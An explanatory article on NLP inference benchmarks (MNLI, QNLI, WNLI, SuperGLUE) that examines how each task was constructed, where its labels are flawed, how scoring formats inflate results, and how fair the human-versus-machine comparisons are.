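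The same models' MNLI scores range from 67% to 89%, but the differences are a poor guide to how good the models are. Muse Glimmer's low score comes mainly from its preference for one label. Grok 4.7, a reasoning model, has the second-lowest MNLI score and the highest score on Adversarial NLI. Across the eight language models, the correlation between MNLI and Adversarial NLI scores is about 0.01, and between MNLI and RTE about 0.46. Eight models are too few for a precise estimate, and Grok's scores come from only 400 items per task. Still, scores on two tests of the same ability should correlate more strongly than this. OLMo 3 32B and the fine-tuned RoBERTa are within two points of each other on MNLI but 20 points apart on RTE.

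### Whether models have seen the test

Language models learn from huge amounts of web text, which could include MNLI itself. Such contamination could raise a model's MNLI score without improving its performance on other tests. To look for it, Madaan and colleagues trained two Llama-style models from scratch and searched the training text for passages that also occur in the benchmarks. Many MNLI items had some overlap, but leaving those items out hardly changed the scores. The overlap probably comes from the premises, which MNLI's creators took from public documents.

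Talman and Chatzikyriakidis ran a similar search in the public training text of an earlier OLMo model. They found the premises of 21% of MNLI items but only 1% to 4% of the longer hypotheses. They also checked whether the models handled damaged text better when its premise had appeared in the training data. Seven of 80 comparisons across MNLI and Adversarial NLI showed a clear difference, and the models did better with the previously seen premises in some of these and worse in others.

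Searches for exact matches miss paraphrased copies, and only the companies that train models such as GPT-4o can search the training data. The new Wikipedia items are stronger evidence than these searches, since no model could have memorised them. Contamination may still have raised some MNLI scores, but it can't explain why all eight models got at least 98% of the new items right.

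## Question answering presented as entailment: QNLI

QNLI's questions come from SQuAD, the Stanford Question Answering Dataset. Its annotators wrote about 100,000 questions on paragraphs from some 500 Wikipedia articles. In SQuAD, a program gets a question and a paragraph and must pick out the words that answer it. Wang and colleagues turned this into a yes-or-no task about pairs of texts.

### From a paragraph to labelled pairs

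*Transforming Question Answering Datasets Into Natural Language Inference Datasets* (Demszky, Guu and Liang, 2018) quotes parts of three sentences from a SQuAD paragraph about early electric motors. The paper gives the question only as a rewritten statement, but the original must have been something like "How fast did Sturgeon and Davenport's motors run?"

To make QNLI, Wang and colleagues paired each question with every sentence in its paragraph and dropped pairs with little word overlap. They labelled a pair "entailment" if the sentence contained the answer. The motor sentences would get these labels:

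| Sentence paired with the question | Contains the answer? | Label |
|---|---|---|
| The British scientist William Sturgeon invented a motor. | no | not entailment |
| Following Sturgeon's work, Thomas Davenport built a motor. | no | not entailment |
| "The motors ran at up to 600 revolutions per minute" | yes | entailment |

The sentence about Davenport has both names from the question and the sentence that contains the answer has neither, so a program that picked the sentence most like the question would probably choose the wrong one.

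Wang and colleagues deliberately looked for such cases. They represented each word by a word vector, a list of numbers that is similar for words used in similar ways, and compared the average vector of the question with that of each sentence. They kept every case in which the sentence most similar to the question did not contain the answer, and an equal number in which it did but another sentence was nearly as similar. Always picking the most similar sentence would therefore work only about half the time.

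### Why "entailment" is the wrong word

A question is neither true nor false, so no sentence can entail it, and it can't entail a sentence either. For example, "How fast did the motors run?" doesn't entail that they ran at 600 revolutions per minute.

QNLI's name still leads to experiments with prompts that don't fit the task. *In-Context Learning (and Unlearning) of Length Biases* (2025) lists QNLI as an NLI dataset and gives models the sentence, then the question, then "True or false?" This template makes sense for RTE, where the second text is a statement, but "When did the third Digimon series begin? True or false?" has no sensible answer. A model has to learn from examples that "true" means "the sentence contains the answer".

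The name QNLI would be accurate if the dataset used the conversion by Demszky and colleagues, which combines a question and an answer into a statement. For example, "Who called Taylor?" and "Liz" become "Liz called Taylor". The passage is the premise and the statement is the hypothesis. If the answer is correct, the passage entails the statement. If the answer is wrong, or the passage doesn't answer the question, the label is "not entailment".

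Rewriting questions as statements can be difficult. To combine "Where does Jim go to buy groceries?" with "Trader Joe's", a program has to recognise that "where" belongs with "go", not "buy", and supply the word "to". The researchers' rule-based program wrote that Madonna "was born in August 16, 1958". A neural network they trained on statements from crowdworkers got the preposition right, and its output exactly matched a human-written statement about half the time. They used the network to make more than 500,000 pairs from five question-answering datasets.

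They used only two labels because a wrong answer doesn't always produce a contradiction, and an unanswerable question doesn't always produce a neutral pair. Suppose the passage says "The score was negative", the question asks for the exact score, and the proposed answer is 10. The passage doesn't give the score, but it rules out 10.

Crowdworkers checked 2,000 pairs based on film plots. They rated over 90% of the statements made from correct answers as more likely true than false, and about 80% of those made from incorrect answers as not likely to be true. Their ratings therefore cast doubt on roughly one in five "not entailment" labels.

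Combining a question and its answer into a statement can also make a model's task easier. *Reading Comprehension as Natural Language Inference* (2020) found that a RoBERTa model did much better on a set of exam questions with such statements than with the question and answer simply placed one after the other.

The statement form would have a serious drawback for QNLI, though, because the hypothesis would contain the answer. Only one of the three motor sentences includes "600 revolutions per minute", so a program could pick that sentence by matching words. Because QNLI uses the question without the answer, the program has to work out that it needs to look for a speed.

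### Two borderline items

Suppose the question is "Which British scientist invented a motor?" and the answer is "Sturgeon". The sentence that begins "Following Sturgeon's work" contains the name but doesn't answer the question. A conversion program that searched for the answer string would wrongly label this pair "entailment". One that used the answer's position in the paragraph would correctly label it "not entailment". Wang and colleagues write of "the answer sentence", in the singular, which suggests that they used the position.

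Other datasets rely on matching strings, including one that *Sentence Pair Scoring* (2016) introduced. Using the answer's position has the opposite weakness, because if a paragraph answers a question twice, only one of the two sentences counts as correct.

The other borderline item is the original question about speed. On its own, "The motors ran at up to 600 revolutions per minute" doesn't identify whose motors they were. The sentences before it help, although "the motors" could still mean only Davenport's. QNLI gives the program only that sentence with the question and labels the pair "entailment".

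*Attention Flows* (2020) quotes a similar item, which pairs the question "What percentage of this farmland grows wheat?" with the sentence "More than 50% of this area grows wheat." The label is right only if "this area" refers to the farmland. A program can get such items right by assuming that the sentence is about whatever the question is about, which is another case of reference determinacy.

These items are probably common. Demszky and colleagues examined 100 pairs they had made from SQuAD and found that 27 required information from several sentences, compared with 2 of 100 MNLI pairs. The share among QNLI's "entailment" pairs may be higher, because Wang and colleagues favoured answer sentences that don't resemble the question, and replacing two names with "the motors" reduces the resemblance. For WikiQA, a similar dataset, *On the Importance of Adaptive Data Collection for Extremely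 Imbalanced Pairwise Tasks* (2020) puts the Wikipedia article's title before each sentence to supply some context, but QNLI doesn't include titles.

### Judging sentences alone or against each other

Wang and colleagues explain in a footnote that programs could solve the first release of QNLI as an easier task than the one the paper describes, and that an updated release fixes this. The first release expired on January 30, 2019.

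Comparing sentences was evidently the easier task. Suppose a program gives the Davenport sentence a 70% chance of containing the answer and the sentence about speed an 80% chance. If it labels each pair separately, it labels both "entailment" and gets one wrong. If it is designed to use the fact that only one of the two can be right, it chooses the sentence with the higher score and gets both labels right.

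Liu, He and colleagues (2019), in *Multi-Task Deep Neural Networks for Natural Language Understanding*, trained BERT to compare sentences in this way. The model gives every candidate sentence A for a question Q a relevance score, Rel(Q, A), and converts the scores into probabilities:

P(A | Q) = exp(Rel(Q, A)) / Σ exp(Rel(Q, A′))

The sum covers all the candidates for that question, and training raises the probability of the correct one. On the first release's development set, BERT-large scored 90.5% when classifying each pair separately and 96.1% when comparing candidates, which removed nearly three fifths of the errors.

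A gain of this size doesn't require any better reading. Assume that correct sentences score higher than incorrect ones by some average amount, with random errors that follow a bell curve. A program that judges one sentence goes wrong if its error is more than half the gap. A program that compares two sentences goes wrong only if their errors together close the whole gap, which is less likely. If p is the accuracy for single sentences, the accuracy for choosing between two is

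p₂ = Φ(√2 × Φ⁻¹(p))

where Φ(x) is the share of a bell curve that lies below x standard deviations above its mean. For p = 90.5%, the formula gives 96.8%, close to what BERT achieved.

After the updated release, developers could still find items with the same question and compare their sentences. *XLNet* (2019) and *RoBERTa* (2019) describe doing this for their test submissions, but report ordinary classification on the development set for a fair comparison with BERT. *RoBERTa* acknowledges that comparing candidates "significantly simplifies the task". Zhu, Cheng and colleagues (2019) did the same in *FreeLB*, a method for fine-tuning models.

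| Model | Release | Pairs judged alone | Sentences compared | Formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-large | first | 90.5 | 96.1 | 96.8 |
| XLNet | updated | 93.9 | 98.6 | 98.6 |
| RoBERTa | updated | 94.7 | 98.9 | 98.9 |
| RoBERTa with FreeLB | updated | 95.0 | 98.8 | 99.0 |

Only the BERT row is a clean comparison. The higher scores in the other rows are test-set scores from ensembles, which combine the answers of several trained models, so the close match with the formula is partly luck.

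Still, ensembles can't explain most of the gain. *ELECTRA* (2020) reports test results for a single model without such tricks. The model scored 90.7% on matched MNLI, almost the same as the RoBERTa ensemble's 90.8%, but its 95.5% on QNLI was 3.4 points below the ensemble's score. For XLNet, the 4.7-point difference in the table adds about half a point to its overall GLUE score, which was only 1.3 points above the human estimate.

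The comparison with people is unfair for the same reason. Crowdworkers in Nangia and Bowman's study labelled individual pairs and scored 91.2% on the first release. Nangia and Bowman list BERT at 92.7%, also as a first-release score. But BERT had the same score on the leaderboard in late February 2019, after that release had expired, and they note that BERT gained 1.6 points on the updated test set. BERT therefore probably scored 91.1% on the first release, about level with the crowdworkers.

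### What simple models can do

In Wang and colleagues' 2018 tests, a classifier that saw only the averaged word vectors of the question and the sentence scored 72.1% on QNLI, where guessing would get about 50%. Averaging discards word order, so this model couldn't distinguish "Davenport followed Sturgeon" from "Sturgeon followed Davenport". The best model in the paper, which did take word order into account, scored 79.8%. (The development results for the averaged vectors are 62.5% on QNLI and 71.9% on RTE, but the two columns appear to have changed places.)

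The classifier probably reached 72.1% by learning which kinds of words go together. A question with "when" usually needs a sentence with a date, and a question with "how fast" needs one with a number. Simply preferring sentences that resemble the question can't explain the result, because the pairs were selected to keep that from working. Matching kinds of words is a sensible first step in finding an answer, but it has little to do with entailment.

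BERT also kept most of its accuracy on QNLI when Nangia and Bowman trained it on only 500 items. They suggest this is partly because both QNLI and BERT's pretraining text come from English Wikipedia.

Wang and colleagues don't report a test of QNLI like the hypothesis-only tests of MNLI. A model given the sentences without the questions might well score above 50%, because annotators tend to ask about names, dates and quantities, and some sentences contain none of these. Taking the sentences that don't answer the question from the same paragraphs as those that do limits this clue but doesn't remove it.

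### A useful test under another name

Nangia and Bowman call QNLI "an answer sentence selection task", which makes it easier to defend. Finding the sentence that answers a question is a long-established problem and an obvious part of building a search engine. Items with unclear references are also less troubling in a search engine, because a user who sees the sentence about the motors can click through to the paragraph.

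*Advancing Vietnamese Information Retrieval with Learning Objective and Benchmark* (2025) turns a Vietnamese version of QNLI into a ranking test with over 1,000 samples and describes it as a test of "answer-searching capability".

Comparing candidates is also normal in answer selection. *MS-Ranker* (2020) tests models on WikiQA, which has 243 test questions from Bing users and nearly ten candidate sentences for each. Models score higher when they rank correct sentences near the top. Choosing between two sentences, as QNLI allows, is much easier than choosing among ten.

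Judging each pair alone is the more demanding version of QNLI, and it is useful in practice because a search engine may not find any sentence that contains the answer. Wang and colleagues wanted to remove SQuAD's assumption that one of the sentences does, but systems that compared candidates relied on it again.

The defence is convincing within its limits, but it is not a reason to count QNLI as evidence about entailment. Even in the 2018 results, gains on MNLI did not always come with gains on QNLI. Adding ELMo (early pretrained word vectors that take context into account) to the simplest model raised its matched MNLI accuracy from 70.3% to 72.9% but lowered its QNLI accuracy from 75.7% to 71.7%.

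## Pronoun resolution presented as entailment: WNLI

WNLI comes from the Winograd Schema Challenge, which, like the source of QNLI, tests something other than entailment. The computer scientist Hector Levesque proposed the challenge in 2010 as an alternative to the Turing test, in which a computer tries to pass for a human in conversation. A program must instead work out what a pronoun refers to in sentences that people understand easily but that seem to require common sense.

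### One schema, four pairs

A Winograd schema is a pair of sentences that differ in only a word or two, where the difference changes what a pronoun refers to. In one schema about two longtime rivals, the first sentence, slightly shortened, is "Frank felt vindicated when Bill revealed that he was the winner". Most readers take "he" to mean Frank, but if "crushed" replaces "vindicated", they take it to mean Bill.

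To turn such puzzles into inference items, Wang and colleagues used the sentence as the premise and replaced the pronoun with each candidate to make the hypotheses. The schema about Frank and Bill gives four pairs:

| Frank felt … | Hypothesis | Label |
|---|---|---|
| vindicated | Frank was the winner | entailment |
| vindicated | Bill was the winner | not entailment |
| crushed | Frank was the winner | not entailment |
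| crushed | Bill was the winner | entailment |

The twin sentences protect the original challenge against simple tricks. A program that always picks the name nearest to the pronoun chooses Bill both times, so it gets one sentence right and the other wrong. The same happens with any clue that doesn't depend on the changed word.

*The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* (Kocijan, Davis and colleagues, 2022) lists further conditions. The meanings of single words must not give away the answer, which rules out "The women stopped taking the pills because they were [pregnant/carcinogenic]", since pills can't be pregnant. Words that often occur together must not give it away either, so a sentence about a racecar and a school bus fails if the changed word is "fast", which often occurs with "racecar".

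### Entailment or the best reading

Inferring "Frank was the winner" from the first sentence takes two steps. A reader first decides that "he" means Frank, then concludes that Frank won, because a person can only reveal something true. The second step is an entailment even in the strict logical sense, but it is trivial, and if "he" meant Bill, the same step would show that Bill won.

All the difficulty is in the first step, where the reader chooses between two grammatical readings. Frank might have insisted for years that Bill was the better player, and feel vindicated when Bill wins. So until the pronoun is resolved, the sentence entails neither hypothesis in the possible-worlds sense. Under the looser RTE rule, the label is acceptable because a typical reader would infer that Frank most likely won.

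The best reading can also depend on the reader's culture. In another schema, Bob paid for Charlie's college education, but Charlie now acts as though it never happened, and "he" is either hurt or ungrateful. Kocijan and colleagues point out that the schema might not work well in cultures where college is nearly free.

The label "not entailment" covers both contradiction and neutral here, as it does in RTE. If Frank was the winner, "Bill was the winner" is false. In the example that gave the schemas their name, from Terry Winograd's 1972 thesis, city councilmen refuse demonstrators a permit because "they" feared violence. The councilmen feared violence, but the demonstrators may have feared it too, so "The demonstrators feared violence" is neutral.

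### Why memorising fails

Suppose the training set pairs the "vindicated" sentence with "Frank was the winner", labelled "entailment", and the development set pairs the "crushed" sentence with the same hypothesis, labelled "not entailment". A model that has memorised the label for "Frank was the winner" will get the development item wrong. Wang and colleagues report that the two sets share hypotheses in this way. They call the development set "adversarial" and attribute this to a quirk of the data.

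Six models trained on all nine GLUE tasks together scored between 9.9% and 32.4% on the WNLI development set. Reversing every answer from the lowest-scoring model would have raised its score to 90.1%, so the model had learned a lot about the hypotheses but nothing useful about pronouns.

Seven of the other eleven models scored exactly 56.3%, probably because they gave the same answer every time. The models trained on WNLI alone may have avoided memorising the training items because the researchers chose the version of each with the best development score, and memorisation lowers that score.

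The test items come from different texts, so memorising the training data neither helps nor hurts there. But the quirk prevents developers from checking their progress in the usual way, since a falling development score may only mean that the model is learning its training data.

### How much 146 items can show

Each of the 146 test items is worth 0.7 percentage points. For a program whose true accuracy is 65.1%, the margin of error at the usual 95% level is

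1.96 × √(0.651 × 0.349 / 146) ≈ 0.077

or about 8 points either way. At 90% accuracy, it is about 5 points.

Kocijan and colleagues defend small tests by arguing that 100 items are more than enough to distinguish a program that guesses from people, who get about 95% right. That is true, but many leaderboard comparisons are much closer. In 2019, several leading systems scored either 89.0% or 90.4%, a difference of two items.

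The real margin is probably wider, because the items are not independent. If every pronoun had two candidates, half the items would be entailments, but only 51 of the 146 are, probably because many test passages have three or more candidates. If each pronoun has exactly one right answer in the test, there are 51 pronouns with an average of nearly three candidates each. A system that picks one candidate per pronoun then loses two items for each mistake, the one it wrongly accepted and the one it should have accepted. A single pronoun could therefore account for the gap between 89.0% and 90.4%.

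People's lead over machines on GLUE in May 2019 came from WNLI's few items. According to Nangia and Bowman, the leading system averaged 83.9 and people averaged 87.1. On WNLI, the system scored only 65.1, the same as always guessing "not entailment", while people scored 95.9. Without WNLI, the averages would have been about level, at 86.2 for the system and 85.9 for people.

XLNet has an overall score of 88.4 on the leaderboard that Zhu and colleagues reproduce. Beating this constant guess on WNLI accounts for 2.8 of those points. Without them, XLNet would have scored 85.6 and fallen below the human estimate.

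### A broken test or a weakness in models

BERT's developers left out what they called "the problematic WNLI set". Nangia and Bowman quote this remark and add that several other papers excused poor results by suggesting that the task must be broken. The developers had grounds for complaint, because the training set is tiny, the development set is misleading, and none of Wang and colleagues' own models had done better than always guessing the same label.

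Nangia and Bowman reply that the task can't be broken if people do so well on it. Their crowdworkers scored 95.9%, one of the highest human scores on the nine tasks, and 97.5% on the items where all five workers agreed. BERT scored 59.3% on those items. If BERT answered "not entailment" throughout, this is lower than its overall 65.1% only because the unanimous items included a larger share of entailments. Nangia and Bowman conclude that tasks with little training data and no simple cues are a "serious (and sometimes unacknowledged) blind spot" for neural networks.

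The human score is good evidence that the labels are sound, but it doesn't show which ability the models lacked. A person can tell from a few WNLI items that the task is to resolve a pronoun, whereas a model has to learn this from 634 labelled pairs in which nothing marks the pronoun. BERT might have been unable to resolve the pronouns, or it might not have learned that the labels depended on them. Presenting the same items as a choice between referents is one way to distinguish these explanations.

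### Choosing between referents

Kocijan, Creţu and colleagues (2019) did this with BERT in *A Surprisingly Robust Trick for the Winograd Schema Challenge*. Each WNLI hypothesis repeats part of its premise with the pronoun replaced, so a program can find the pronoun and one candidate by comparing the two texts. The researchers treated all the other nouns in the premise as candidates too. They then hid the pronoun and had BERT estimate each candidate's probability in its place, which is close to the word-guessing task BERT was pretrained on. If the hypothesis's candidate was the most probable, the answer was "entailment".

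They also trained BERT on other pronoun puzzles. If c₁ is the right candidate, c₂ the wrong one and s the sentence, training reduces

L = −log P(c₁ | s) + α × max(0, log P(c₂ | s) − log P(c₁ | s) + β)

The first term rewards the model for making the right candidate probable. The second adds a penalty, scaled by α, unless the right candidate beats the wrong one by a margin of β.

The researchers trained on an existing collection of 1,322 puzzles, similar to Winograd schemas but easier, and on 2.4 million Wikipedia sentences. In each Wikipedia sentence, a noun occurs twice and the program hides the second occurrence. The researchers did not train on any of WNLI's own items, because some of those items share a premise.

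| Extra training for BERT | Accuracy on the WNLI test set |
|---|---|
| None | 65.8% |
| Wikipedia sentences | 71.2% |
| Pronoun puzzles | 71.9% |
| Both | 74.7% |

To the researchers' knowledge, this was the first model to beat the constant guess. If a program picks at random among three candidates for a pronoun, it gets all three items right when the pick is correct and only one right when the pick is wrong, for an average of 5/9, or 56%. BERT's 65.8% in the first row is higher, which suggests that it could already resolve some pronouns before it was trained on any puzzles.

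*A Review of Winograd Schema Challenge Datasets and Approaches* (2020) lists BERT systems that soon scored higher, at 83.6% and 89.0%, the latter with an ensemble.

*RoBERTa* also reports 89.0% from an ensemble, without any added pronoun data. The paper calls WNLI's premise-hypothesis format "challenging to work with" and instead uses SuperGLUE's version of the data, which marks the pronoun and a candidate referent. It trains the model to score the correct referent above other noun phrases extracted from the same sentence. This method can use only the training items whose marked candidate is correct, so it discards more than half of an already tiny training set. The ensemble still scored 24 points above the constant guess.

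RoBERTa was also a stronger model than BERT, so its success doesn't show how much the format contributed. *Precise Task Formalization Matters in Winograd Schema Evaluations* (Liu, Huang and colleagues, 2020) separates the effect of the format from that of the model by training the same models in six formats, with 60 runs for each. It uses the SuperGLUE version of the task, not WNLI. In SuperGLUE's baseline format, the model judges one marked candidate at a time. In the format that RoBERTa's developers used, it compares the candidates and reuses the part of the pretrained model that predicts missing words. Switching from the first format to the second raised accuracy on the development items by 21.1 percentage points for RoBERTa and 10.5 for BERT.

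On the test items, where the researchers combined the five best runs of each format, the difference was only 6 points (80% against 86%). The better format seems to help largely by making good results depend less on luck, since RoBERTa's accuracy varied less from run to run with it. Liu and colleagues credit the multiple-choice format alone with 2 to 6 points, although this benefit may not extend to WinoGrande, a much larger collection of crowdsourced puzzles that they also tested. They consider such gains irrelevant to the task's purpose, because a list of candidates doesn't improve a model's reasoning.

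Comparing candidates also raised scores on QNLI, but there it brought back an assumption that the GLUE team had wanted to remove. For WNLI, comparing candidates restores the original task, because the Winograd Schema Challenge was always a choice between candidates. Wang and colleagues had warned that a WNLI score might not correspond to a score on the unconverted puzzles.

Both sides of the dispute were therefore partly right. Models of the time couldn't learn the task from 634 sentence pairs, as Nangia and Bowman held. But a score of 65.1% was poor evidence of how well models resolve pronouns, because much of the failure disappeared when developers changed the format. The high scores are also poor evidence about entailment, because all the WNLI systems in the 2022 survey by Kocijan and colleagues first convert the items back into pronoun puzzles.

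### Flaws in the schemas

A high score might still be good evidence of common sense, which Levesque wanted to measure, but only if the schemas meet the conditions set for them. Kocijan and colleagues, two of whom helped develop the challenge, now say that most of these conditions are hard to check. For example, it is often unclear where the meaning of a word ends and common sense begins.

Earlier researchers found that simple association can solve 37 of the 273 sentences in the standard collection. In one, a tree falls through the roof of a house, and the speaker has to get "it" repaired or removed. People repair roofs and remove trees, so a program can work out what "it" refers to without understanding what happened.

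Elazar, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Back to Square One*, looked for such clues automatically. They tested a RoBERTa model, trained on WinoGrande, on 136 pairs of twins from the standard collection. They then removed the two candidates from the sentence, leaving something like "doesn't fit into because it is too large", or kept only the part with the pronoun. The model was given the candidates separately and still had to choose between them. They also introduced a stricter score that gives credit only when a model gets both twins right.

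| What the model saw | Single sentences right | Both twins right |
|---|---|---|
| Whole sentence | 89.7% | 79.4% |
| Sentence without the candidates | 60.7% | 40.4% |
| Only the part with the pronoun | 64.9% | 33.9% |
| Guessing | 50% | 25% |

The damaged sentences make little sense, so scores above chance suggest that the model relied on clues in the wording, or on schemas it had already seen in web text during pretraining.

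In the first row, an accuracy of 89.7% on 272 sentences means 28 errors, and 79.4% on 136 pairs means 28 failed pairs. Each failed pair therefore contains exactly one error, so in about a fifth of the pairs the model chose the same referent for both sentences even though the decisive word had changed.

Elazar and colleagues also tested models without any training on pronoun puzzles. They replaced the pronoun with the right referent and hid the decisive word, so the model had to choose between "large" and "small" for "the trophy is too …". On WinoGrande, RoBERTa got 54.9% of single sentences right but got both sentences right in 12.5% of pairs, and no model reached the 25% of pairs expected from guessing. The researchers describe this as random performance and conclude that the models had learned their apparent common sense from the training puzzles.

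The two RoBERTa figures together imply that it chose the same word for both twins about 85% of the time, whereas a guesser would do so half the time, so "random" is not quite accurate. The model may have preferred the more common word, which could hide some commonsense knowledge. On the standard collection, the best model got 57.6% of pairs right in this test, well above chance, but Elazar and colleagues discount that result because of the clues they had found in that collection.

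Kocijan and colleagues accept in their review that solving Winograd schemas is not a substitute for testing common sense. They had assumed that a program would need common sense to resolve these pronouns because people seem to use it. Several colleagues had warned them early on, including Douglas Hofstadter, who predicted in 2011 that engineers would find clever tricks for this one kind of sentence. They also claim that language models show little sign of consistent common sense, but this applies only to models from 2022 and earlier.

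WNLI's test set, which is drawn from fiction, has a weakness of its own. Kocijan and colleagues note that not all WNLI items have a twin. In a published puzzle of this kind, from *Little Women*, Mrs. March gives a mother tea and gruel while "she" dresses the baby as tenderly as if it were her own. Readers know that the baby belongs to the mother, so "she" must be Mrs. March. A program that always chose the subject of the sentence would also get this right, and there is no twin sentence on which the same rule would fail.

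## What SuperGLUE and Adversarial NLI changed and kept

By mid-2019, programs had passed the estimated human score on GLUE, and two successors appeared that year. SuperGLUE replaced most of GLUE's tasks with harder ones. Adversarial NLI kept MNLI's task but paid annotators to write hypotheses that a model would get wrong. Both made high scores harder to reach, but neither clarified what "entailment" means.

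### How SuperGLUE chose its tasks

Wang and colleagues kept the two GLUE tasks they considered hardest, RTE and the Winograd puzzles. They invited other researchers to propose more and received about 30 proposals. A task had to test understanding of English text and be too hard for current programs but solvable by most college-educated English speakers. It also needed an automatic measure that agrees with human judgement, public training data, a fairly simple format and a suitable licence. The team then tested people and BERT on the remaining candidates and dropped any task that people needed extensive training to do or on which BERT came too close to the human score.

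SuperGLUE left out PAWS, which tests whether two sentences made of nearly the same words in a different order mean the same thing. BERT scored 91.9% on it and the crowdworkers 84%. SuperGLUE also left out a test of whether a search query is a well-formed question, because the gap between people, at 88.4%, and BERT, at 82.3%, was too small.

None of these criteria requires a task to be clearly defined. The required gap between human and BERT scores happens to exclude some vague tasks, because people score badly when they can't guess the expected label. But a vaguely defined task can still pass if people share an unstated way of reading it that BERT hasn't learned. RTE passed easily, with a human score of 93.6%. The rule can also exclude a well-defined task. Asking whether two sentences mean the same thing is at least as clear as asking what a typical reader would infer, and HANS had just shown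 that BERT, when trained on MNLI, often ignored word order. Wang and colleagues caution that their human scores depend on how clear the instructions were and how hard the workers tried.

### The inference tasks

Three of SuperGLUE's eight tasks continue GLUE's inference tasks in some form, as does a diagnostic set that doesn't count toward the score. The last column gives the best result among the five leading systems that *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?* lists for 2023.

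| Task | Training items | Test items | Most frequent answer | BERT | BERT, trained on MNLI first | People | Best system, 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RTE (accuracy) | 2,500 | 3,000 | 50.3 | 71.6 | 79.0 | 93.6 | 96.0 |
| CommitmentBank (F1) | 250 | 250 | 21.7 | 75.7 | 84.7 | 95.8 | 98.6 |
| Winograd puzzles (accuracy) | 554 | 146 | 65.1 | 64.3 | – | 100.0 | 98.6 |
| Diagnostic set (correlation) | none | 1,104 | 0.0 | 23.0 | 38.0 | 77.0 | 72.9 |

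SuperGLUE kept RTE with the same data and definition, which requires only that the hypothesis be most likely true. One item's text reports that Dana Reeve, the widow of the actor Christopher Reeve, has died of lung cancer. The hypothesis is that Christopher Reeve had an accident, and the label is "not entailment". Many readers know that a riding accident paralysed Reeve, so the label makes sense only if a hypothesis must not rest on background knowledge alone. SuperGLUE dropped MNLI as a task, but MNLI still affects the results, since training BERT on it first added more than seven points on RTE.

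CommitmentBank is new, and it tests something different, namely how committed a speaker is to the truth of a clause. Each text contains a clause inside a larger sentence, often after a verb such as "think" or "know", and the hypothesis is that clause on its own. In their version of the task, Wang and colleagues asked crowdworkers to rate how certain the speaker is that the clause is true, from 1 (certain it is true) to 7 (certain it is false), and then grouped the ratings into the three NLI labels. For example, someone who says of Artemis "I didn't know she had a sense of humor" is certain that Artemis has one. Someone who asks "do you think we are, setting a trend?" is committed to neither answer, so the label is neutral.

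This settles two points that MNLI's instructions leave open. Speakers are committed to what they presuppose, and asking a question does not commit them to an answer. But the label then describes what a speaker believes. Under the possible-worlds definition, a sincere speaker's belief doesn't entail anything about Artemis, because the speaker could be wrong.

SuperGLUE includes only CommitmentBank items on which more than 80% of annotators agreed. The contested items were practice material for the crowdworkers. *From Disagreement to Understanding* criticises the common assumption that every pair has one true label and that disagreement is noise. Leaving out contested items avoids giving them a false label, but the score then doesn't measure how a program handles a speaker whose beliefs are unclear.

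SuperGLUE's Winograd task drops the entailment format. A program is given a sentence with a marked pronoun and a marked noun, and predicts whether the pronoun refers to the noun. Wang and colleagues made sure that no sentence appears in both the training and development sets, an overlap that had pushed WNLI development scores far below chance. People scored 100% on the 146 test items, compared with 95.9% on WNLI. Some of the earlier human errors may have come from the format, though different workers took the two tests. BERT still did slightly worse than a program that always gives the same answer.

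SuperGLUE kept GLUE's diagnostic set but merged two of its labels, neutral and contradiction, into "not entailment". It made this one change because it had dropped MNLI, so developers had to label the diagnostic pairs with the model they had trained for RTE, which has only two labels. CommitmentBank is therefore the only part of SuperGLUE that tests whether a model can distinguish a contradicted hypothesis from a neutral one.

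The change also mixed two definitions of entailment. Crowdworkers on the diagnostic set were told to judge whether the second text is "necessarily true" given the first. But they practised on RTE items, for which "most likely true" is enough, and the programs learned from RTE too. A program that has learned RTE's looser standard perfectly should get some diagnostic pairs wrong. The instructions also use "necessarily" loosely. In their first example, moving to London implies moving to England, but that inference fails the strict test for the same reason as the pair about Algerians in Paris.

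### Scores above the human level

By 2023, people ranked eighth on the SuperGLUE leaderboard. *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?* compares the human scores with those of the five best systems and finds that machines did better on six of ten tasks. It counts two diagnostic sets along with the eight scored tasks.

Of the six tests on which some system beat people, Winogender should not count. This second diagnostic set checks whether a program changes its answer when "he" becomes "she" in a sentence. Wang and colleagues warn that a program can get a perfect score for consistency by giving the same answer every time. Only Vega v2 beat the human score of 99.3, with 100.0. On the other diagnostic set it scored −0.4, as nearly constant answers would, while the other four systems scored between 68 and 73. Vega v2 also had the highest RTE score of the five, so its developers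 probably submitted placeholder answers for both diagnostic sets. Without Winogender, some system beat people on five of the eight scored tasks.

The study lists several reasons why even these comparisons are unfair. One is that systems answered every test item, while people usually answered a sample. The sample was 500 of 3,000 items for RTE and 100 of 3,245 for BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about Wikipedia passages. A random sample doesn't favour either side, but it makes the human score less certain. The human score of 89.0% on BoolQ has a margin of error of about six points, and the best system led by 3.4. On RTE the margin of error is about two points, and the best system led by 2.4.

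On CommitmentBank, the workers' accuracy was 98.9%, or about one mistake in 100 items. Their F1 score was lower, at 95.8, because SuperGLUE averages F1 equally over the three labels and few items are neutral. One wrong answer on a neutral item can account for most of the gap between the workers and the best system.

Other complaints concern how the researchers measured human performance. For most tasks they took a majority vote among several people, but for WiC, a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, they averaged individual scores. Pay ranged from $3.60 to $23.75 an hour. Low pay may have made some workers careless, though the study contains no direct evidence of this.

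The errors in the answer keys are more serious. One BoolQ passage says that shower gel is a "perfectly acceptable substitute to shampoo", but the expected answer to "is it bad to wash your hair with shower gel" is yes. In an RTE item, the text says that very few women sit in parliament in most Pacific countries. The hypothesis, "Women are poorly represented in parliament", doesn't mention the Pacific, yet the label is entailment. The study gives examples but doesn't estimate how common such errors are.

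Some of its corrections are open to dispute. In another RTE item, the company Compuware claims that former employees revealed trade secrets after moving to IBM, and the hypothesis is "Trade secrets were stolen". The gold label is "not entailment", which the study considers wrong or at least highly misleading. But when Bernardy and Chatzikyriakidis rejudged RTE items, they went in the opposite direction, rejecting 12 entailments because the annotators had treated somebody's claim as a fact.

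The study also objects to a CommitmentBank item in which a speaker says "I don't think they should abolish it" and the clause "they should abolish it" is labeled a contradiction, on the grounds that not thinking something is true doesn't make it false. The objection is right if the task is to judge what follows from the text, but it doesn't apply if the task is to judge what the speaker believes, since people who say "I don't think so" usually mean that they think not. The label is reasonable as a judgment of the speaker's belief, but the task should not have been called entailment.

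Another criticism of CommitmentBank, and a harder one to answer, is that most of its items follow a few patterns. A clause after "I don't think" is usually a contradiction, and a clause without such a phrase is usually an entailment. A program could learn this from 250 training items without working out what anyone believes.

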